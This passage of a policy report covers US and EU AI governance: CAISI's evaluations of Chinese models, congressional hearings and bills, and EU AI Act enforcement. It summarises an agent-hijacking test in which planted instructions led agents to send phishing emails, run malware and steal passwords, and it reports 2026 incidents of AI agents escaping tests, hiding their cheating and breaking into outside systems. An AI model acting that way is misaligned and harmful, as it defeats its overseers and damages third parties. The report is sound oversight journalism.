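The committee had no power to penalise DeepSeek, and American agencies have little power over a company based in China. They have more power over Nvidia, the American company whose chips DeepSeek used. The committee demanded answers from Nvidia about those chips and announced an investigation (Huot-Marchand, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, 2025). At about the same time, the Commerce Department imposed new restrictions on chip exports (Mintz, *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*, 2025). So competition with China can bring an American company under investigation because of whom it supplies rather than how safe its products are.

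The committee recommended wider and better-enforced export controls. It also urged the government to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise related to advanced AI", as quoted in PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. Export controls might reduce catastrophic risk by slowing careless foreign developers, but they don't make American developers more careful.

### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

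CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He directed CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in the adversaries'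 systems. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so the office that looks for dangers in American models also has to help protect their developers from foreign regulators.

The centre changed its name again in 2026, after Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The page of the same name from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists almost the same tasks as before. The list still covers catastrophic misuse through biological and chemical weapons. It doesn't mention loss of control, but it introduces its examples with "such as", so loss of control could still be included. The centre is to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, even though the agents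 known to have escaped from their tests in 2026 were American.

The centre's staff have nevertheless worked on related problems. NIST lists a new set of practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI models, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. Companies can ignore these guidelines, and CAISI can't fine anyone, so it affects enforcement mainly through the evidence it produces and publishes.

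### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

In September 2025 CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones CAISI built with universities and other agencies. The best American model did better than DeepSeek's models on almost all of them, and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

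Two of the tests concerned security. In the agent hijacking test, CAISI planted malicious instructions where an AI agent would come across them during its work. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. In the jailbreaking test, CAISI used a common trick to try to get models to answer openly malicious requests. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

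These results would matter to a buyer whatever country the model came from. The jailbreaking gap is especially large and is relevant to catastrophic misuse. However, developers of open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, publish the models' internal parameters, so anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards entirely.

CAISI also tested whether models repeat Chinese government narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the American ones, on a set of "politically sensitive questions" described in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). That ratio doesn't show how often users would see such answers, but CAISI published actual rates in December 2025, when it ran an expanded version of the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the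 party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, so most American users would see little of the problem.

Censorship is a legitimate concern, particularly when a government requires it and users don't know. But it isn't directly related to whether a model can help build a weapon or escape human control, and CAISI reported no equivalent test of whether American models repeat their own government's claims. The Trump administration has treated political slant as a defect in both countries' chatbots, though it blames American developers for left-wing bias and Chinese developers for obeying the state.

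Lutnick presented all these results together as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The security figures support a warning about those three models, but CAISI's later work showed that they don't support one about foreign AI in general.

### American models under the same tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gave a Chinese model a mixed report. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, although it held out for less time than closed American models against attacks that CAISI developed automatically. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but in ten longer tasks it never refused to help develop an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. The assessment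 had no section on Chinese narratives. CAISI would probably not have published the hijacking result if it simply produced propaganda against China.

CAISI ran the same tests on American models for comparison, but under slightly different conditions. In the safeguards tests, it used the American models as companies offer them to the public, with any extra filters switched on. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters the Chinese company Z.ai might add to its online service. This is a fair way to assess the risk from a criminal who downloads the model, but it may exaggerate the danger when people use Z.ai's website. CAISI acknowledges that tests through the online service might give different results.

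An assessment of a Chinese model contains the most worrying 2026 results about American models. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, never gained the ability to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

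The testers had switched off the extra safeguards on the American models, and the public versions would refuse more requests. The Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not refuse to attempt the attacks, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. So the American models are more capable of carrying out attacks, but Kimi K3 is easier to misuse. Which is more dangerous depends partly on how well American companies guard their models and control them during tests.

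Since September 2025, every assessment of a named model in NIST's list of publications has concerned a Chinese model. This looks selective, because CAISI has tested both American and Chinese models for similar faults but has published dedicated assessments only of Chinese ones.

CAISI's choice of which companies to assess publicly also has more ordinary explanations. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. Anyone can download most of those models, while CAISI needs cooperation from American companies to test theirs before release, and a company may cooperate less if it expects bad publicity. CAISI is also small. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year for the plan's tasks. Still, competition with China was one of Trump's main reasons for choosing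 the plan's priorities. The choice of companies is therefore clearly tied to a geopolitical agenda, even though the tests themselves seem sound.

In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to unnamed sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By July, CAISI was publishing about Chinese models again. The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. The stated reason was "because they're American companies", Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. That request put national control ahead of an early check by an experienced outside tester.

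The White House has since become more closely involved with CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had received requests to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If the White House can decide which findings are published, the public can't tell whether an American model with no published findings passed its tests.

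### The talks with China

While American agencies concentrated on Chinese products, the two governments began to discuss shared risks. At a White House summit on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House then announced that the leaders had agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Axios reported that the channel would be for incidents and that the United States had also announced a regular dialogue on AI.

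Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke against regulation there, while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to China's official account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

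The most specific commitment, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, was announced only orally. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, whereas the White House's written account of the November 2024 talks included Biden and Xi's agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military AI agreement would work. The dispute over AI chips and export controls also remains open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes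 linger* (Ng, 2026).

None of this gives an official anything to enforce against a company, but it bears on the claim that China would never accept limits. Xi's speeches are weak evidence on that point, because China is behind and would gain if the United States slowed down. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, is somewhat better evidence. It includes a warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, as calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

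Party officials read Qiushi for guidance, so its editors probably weren't writing only to influence Americans. But a warning in a journal doesn't bind Chinese developers. A better test will be whether Beijing restricts a leading Chinese model for reasons other than the model's politics.

### Security as a reason to act

Rivalry with China has helped opponents of binding federal rules, but it hasn't blocked all action on catastrophic risk. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI despite the argument that the US is in a race with China. In Washington, some politicians who dislike regulation have come to believe, because they fear foreign powers, that the government needs to know what American models can do.

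Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directed the National Security Agency (NSA) and other departments to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the NSA also decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", which developers can voluntarily submit for government review before release. The order is a real step towards managing the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks, from an administration that had recently dismissed much AI safety work as overregulation.

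The federal government went further that same month and barred foreigners from using one American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls the ban chaotic. A restriction by nationality does not stop a dangerous American user or prevent an accident inside the company. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic also makes it reasonable to ask whether officials would have treated another developer the same way.

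Some Republicans use competition with China to argue for more openness. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina objected to the reported pause on CAISI's publications (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's work and shared the fear that adversaries would steal or tamper with American technology. But he argued that published tests help American researchers and companies, and deter businesses from using unsafe Chinese models.

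Officials who think mainly about foreign enemies tend to ask what a model could do in an enemy's hands, so they focus on hacking, biological weapons and theft, which cover a large part of catastrophic risk. These officials have less reason to ask whether a developer can control its own model, although the 2026 escapes have made that question harder to ignore.

Their preference for secrecy also affects enforcement by the states. Some test results should stay classified because details of a model's attack skills could help criminals. But secrecy leaves state attorneys general more dependent on what the companies disclose. If an American model did badly on a classified test, California Attorney General Rob Bonta might never find out.

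## What do congressional hearings on AI focus on?

Public congressional hearings on AI in 2025 and 2026 focused on four subjects: harm to children, alleged political censorship, competition with China and, after the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, loss of control. Bills on children have advanced furthest. The main bills on catastrophic risk have sponsors in both parties but were still in committee in September 2026. Committees can also question agency officials in closed session, which gives them a better chance than a state attorney general of finding out what a classified test showed.

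### What a committee can do

Committees can subpoena witnesses and documents, but most witnesses accept an invitation. Lying to Congress is a crime, so an executive who describes a company's safety tests at a hearing takes a greater risk than one who describes them in a blog post. Members can later cite the transcript to justify a bill, and an attorney general can compare the executive's testimony with what the company told its customers.

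Congressional committees can't penalise a company. In a 2020 case over Trump's financial records, the Supreme Court repeated that Congress may not use subpoenas to enforce the law, only to seek information that could help it legislate. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) recommends an inquiry of that kind, which would examine systemic failures in order to inform regulation.

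The majority party largely controls what hearings focus on. Its chairs schedule them and usually decide on subpoenas, while members of the minority mostly have to write letters. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI for its logs of the Hugging Face hack. The company replied on 31 August 2026, but Casar complained in a follow-up letter that it still hadn't released the logs.

### Parents and chatbots

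On 16 September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on chatbots in the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. Three of the five witnesses were parents, and none represented an AI company. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia each had a teenage son who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and a Texas mother testified anonymously about a son who had harmed himself. The other two witnesses came from Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association.

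Senators asked how the children had come to trust the products and what the families could do about it. The Texas mother testified that Character.AI had tried to force her family into private arbitration and cap the company's liability at $100. Her testimony gave senators a specific legal gap to address.

Six weeks later, Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor professionals, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). It would also set criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched. *Senate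 Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* (The Record) reports that civil liberties and privacy groups object that some of the bill's language is too broad.

### Sixteen letters about censorship

In March 2025, six months before Hawley's hearing, House Judiciary Committee chairman Jim Jordan, a Republican, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration because he wanted to know whether officials had pressed the companies to make AI products censor lawful speech.

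Elon Musk's xAI didn't get a letter, possibly because it had never signed Biden's voluntary commitments on AI safety. Its omission looked like a favour, since Musk was then working for Trump, but the 16 recipients were the 16 companies that had signed. A committee looking into what Biden's officials asked of AI companies had a reason to start with them.

Under that explanation, Jordan was not favouring Musk, but a company came under suspicion because it had cooperated with the government on safety. The commitments included outside testing for biological and cyber risks, as well as research on bias. After the letters, companies may be warier of the next voluntary safety agreement, especially if a later Congress could investigate it.

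It's hard to find any enforcement that resulted. Trump's order on "woke AI" followed in July 2025 and made a related complaint, but he had already called for AI free from "ideological bias" in January, before Jordan sent any letters.

### Executives and the race with China

On 8 May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee questioned company executives about competition with China. Local 10's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* (2025) shows Altman beside the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also testified. Senators mostly asked what American companies needed to stay ahead, such as chips, electricity and light regulation.

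In 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful AI systems. Two years earlier, at a hearing led by Blumenthal with Hawley as the senior Republican, he had proposed a federal agency to license such systems. Between the hearings, competition with Chinese companies grew, and OpenAI gained more reason to avoid a licence. After the 2025 hearing, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations.

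The focus on China also shaped a cybersecurity hearing on 4 June 2026, though less than its publicity suggested. According to CyberScoop, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, opened a written statement with "Communist China" and hoped to "win this AI arms race". The House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape* lists witnesses including a Google executive and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, also names the policy analyst Matthew Guariglia. Much of the witnesses' advice would apply whoever the attacker was. According to the committee's summary, they stressed the secure development of American AI and basic security in state and local government.

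The committee's main inquiry into products covered only the risks of adopting Chinese AI models. Its chairman began it in April 2026 with the chairman of the Select Committee on China, which had already reported on DeepSeek.

### After the Hugging Face hack

Members of Congress responded quickly to the hack, at first mostly through letters and remarks at hearings on other subjects. A week after OpenAI disclosed its role, Senator Maria Cantwell raised the hack at a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing. By 11 August, 51 House Democrats had signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic that called for hearings, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their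 rogue AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Republicans controlled both chambers, and in September Hawley became the first chairman to open an inquiry. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own account. Blumenthal questioned the company separately. His letter of 9 September cited reporting that OpenAI had limited its outside auditors to data from a single week (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

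A subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census held the hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes five witnesses. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that had examined the hack, explained how the agents had worked together and tried to hide their cheating. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described companies handing AI research over to AI systems. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described more ordinary weaknesses, such as water utilities with too few staff to monitor their networks.

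Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, dealt most directly with enforcement. He said states could already use negligence, product liability and laws against deception. Criminal law is harder to apply because prosecutors usually have to prove what a person intended. Ohm therefore suggested strict liability when an AI agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure, which means the company would pay for the damage even if it had been careful. Hawley wanted something similar, saying "if you break it, you pay for it."

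Altman testified about beating China but later declined Hawley's invitation to discuss rogue agents. Parents and researchers testify willingly, but executives have good reason to prefer hearings about chips and electricity. Unless a committee issues a subpoena, the subject of a hearing affects whether a company's executives appear in person to answer questions about its conduct.

### Why counting hearings is difficult

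There appears to be no reliable count of AI hearings by subject for 2025 and 2026. Committee calendars list hearings by title, which can be misleading. The June 2026 hearing had a title about cybersecurity, but its chairman's statement was about China. Cantwell used a hearing about telecommunications to discuss an escaped AI model.

Five prominent hearings, held in May and September 2025 and in June, July and September 2026, each had a different subject, according to their titles or announced topics. The chairman, or in July the senior Democrat, stressed China at two of them, loss of control at two and children at one. These five hearings can't show what Congress spends most of its time on.

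Hearing topics depend heavily on individual chairs. Hawley led both the hearing with the parents and the one on rogue agents, and a different chairman might not have held either, since the two subcommittees involved don't have children or AI in their names.

### Where the bills stand

The GUARD Act went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May 2026, and the tracking site Bill Sponsor shows no floor vote. Related bills have moved further. The House passed a package on children's online safety by an overwhelming majority in late June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The four bills approved that day, including this one, also cover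 chatbots. But several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Both parties want to be seen protecting children, but they still can't agree on how strict the law should be.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on catastrophic risk, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025, less than two weeks after the parents testified. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme to test the most advanced systems for dangerous behaviour, including loss of control. A company that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill would fill much of the gap in federal enforcement, because officials could penalise a developer without having to show that it had misled a customer.

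The bill went to the Commerce Committee and stayed there. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) wrote in *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* that Blackburn might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but that industry opposition could stop it. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were asking congressional leaders for a vote by September.

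Hawley's two bills progressed differently partly because they went to different committees. Judiciary handled the GUARD Act, while the evaluation bill went to Commerce, whose chair, Cruz, prefers light regulation. But Commerce also approved the children's bills, so the subject probably mattered too. The evaluation bill would let officials interfere with the development of the most valuable AI models, and no bereaved families appeared in support of it.

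The third proposal came from the House, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists four more backers, for a total of three from each party. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In exchange, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

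This bargain would limit some state powers more than others. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft spares laws of general applicability and laws on how companies use AI after release, including those on companion chatbots, but could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Attorneys general could therefore still sue over harms to children, and probably over false safety claims, but might lose the laws written specifically for catastrophic risk.

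The sponsors introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Sources disagree on how long this version would block state laws. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) says three years, while ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, objects that the bill has no end date. ARI is more likely to be right because it was responding specifically to changes since the draft. It also warns that the bill would block state laws immediately, while the private market of safety assessors that the bill relies on would take years to develop. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

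Other proposals make similar trades. Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blackburn, who supports federal testing, has also proposed a single national framework along Trump's lines (Schmidt, *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*). Legislators can support preemption and still worry about dangerous models.

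Any of these bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Does catastrophic risk belong to one party?

Catastrophic risk seems to concern legislators in both parties. The Republican Hawley and the Democrat Blumenthal have worked together on AI since 2023. Their alliance could be a personal exception, but the Obernolte-Trahan group adds three Republicans and three Democrats. A week after Hugging Face disclosed the hack, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran also proposed a law that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI model shut down in an emergency, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

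Objections to strict rules cross party lines too. At Hawley's hearing, the Democrat Gary Peters and the Republican Joni Ernst worried that China wouldn't slow down if the United States did. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that China's government, which controls the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate unchecked.

The parties' leaders were further apart. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police", while House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's bill as an example of his party's work. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, proposed a federal testing framework in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). So the issue isn't yet exclusive to one party, but Republican leaders, who controlled which bills got a vote, were less willing than Democratic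 leaders to hold one.

### Do hearings steer enforcement?

The dates suggest that hearings mostly follow events, and that enforcers don't wait for hearings. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children. The FTC ordered seven companies to report on their chatbots on 11 September, five days before Hawley's hearing with the parents. Kentucky sued Character.AI four months after the hearing, but the state was already suing other technology companies over children and could draw on the families' lawsuits.

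Action on loss of control followed a similar order. In August 2026, before Hawley opened an inquiry, Iowa and 14 other states told OpenAI to halt its tests. Eight states sued two weeks after the September hearing, using some of the legal claims Ohm had listed, but Florida had already made negligence and deception claims against OpenAI in June.

Legislators had written both the evaluation bill and the House draft before the hack. Both were public before July 2026, but neither had passed. They got more attention only because of the hack and the public warnings from AI company employees that followed.

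A hearing can still help a case that takes years to build. In October 2021, the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee about Instagram's effects on teenagers. A group of attorneys general announced an investigation the next month, and dozens of states sued Meta in 2023. Haugen's documents had reached the press before the hearing, so the leak probably mattered more than the testimony. In a loss-of-control case, the equivalent documents are the logs Casar asked for, which a committee could subpoena.

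## Is European enforcement shaped by the dispute with Washington?

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand records such as OpenAI's logs of the Hugging Face hack. A congressional committee would need a subpoena to force OpenAI to hand them over. Most of the leading developers the Commission supervises are American, and President Trump has threatened tariffs over European fines on American technology companies. By early December, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, but it had not fined any developer under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. American pressure may have slowed some European decisions, but when each law became enforceable explains more about which cases officials have brought.

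### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The rules cover models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train, according to the European Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk if they are about as capable.

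Systemic risk includes catastrophic risk but is broader. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks as systemic risks, along with harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, but no one could enforce them until August 2026.

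Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order a company to reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, while California's frontier law allows at most $1 million per violation. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

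The AI Office has few people for enforcement. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026) that officials wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model. They also asked how much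 access outside testers get and how companies monitor a model after release.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy, but only a few have models large enough for the systemic-risk duties. This difference may explain why more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, even though the Hugging Face hack had happened only a month earlier.

OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), it didn't report an incident in May in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm that they had.

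Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another incident in May, when thousands of its agents allegedly took over a German website. Euractiv says OpenAI never reported it, but *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report. Regnier may have meant the report on Hugging Face. The act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so OpenAI may have read the duty narrowly.

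In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three of these organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but officials found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October, the Commission's scientific advisers held a special meeting on loss of control.

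Lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish either company, because the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the arguments from a Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the act during testing, but said the act applies once a model escapes and affects the European market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the hack to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

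The comparison is intuitive, but it doesn't settle what the law covers. A company can argue that an exempt activity remains exempt even if it goes wrong. Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If judges disagree, then legislators left a gap in the law, and the AI Office's failure to punish anyone for the summer's hacks won't be evidence of political timidity.

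Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may soon test whether the dispute with Washington shapes European enforcement. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

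### What the digital omnibus delayed

While the AI Office prepared to use its new powers, European legislators postponed other parts of the AI Act. The Commission had proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Legislators fast-tracked the part on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules it postponed were due to apply.

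The main delay applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a school place or a public benefit. Providers of these systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Makers of products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. Colorado tried to regulate many similar systems in its original AI Act, which legislators there also postponed.

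The duties on systemic risk were not among those delayed. The omnibus even gave the AI Office more to supervise, including AI built into the largest online platforms and certain AI systems offered by the same company as their underlying model. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent.

The official reason for the delay was that many of the technical standards companies were supposed to follow didn't exist yet. European businesses had also complained about competitiveness. In July 2025, more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That September, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

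In September 2025 Virkkunen said she opposed delaying the act, as reported in MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, but she also stressed that the standards must be ready. They weren't, and two months later the Commission proposed a delay. The unfinished standards could explain her change of position, though it also invites suspicion of pressure from Washington.

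There is some direct evidence of American involvement. The Financial Times reported in November 2025, before the proposal, that a senior EU official had described contacts with the Trump administration about adjusting the AI Act. But the contents of the omnibus suggest that Washington mostly didn't get what it wanted. The omnibus keeps the systemic-risk duties, which fall mainly on American companies, and the delay probably helps European banks and manufacturers as much as American software companies.

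### Tariffs, visa bans and the charge of censorship

American officials complain about the EU's digital rules on two main grounds, one of which is money. On 24 July 2026 Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president tax imports from countries with unreasonable or discriminatory trade practices. The threat of tariffs was credible because the White House had used the same law a day earlier to impose them on more than 60 countries, according to *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026).

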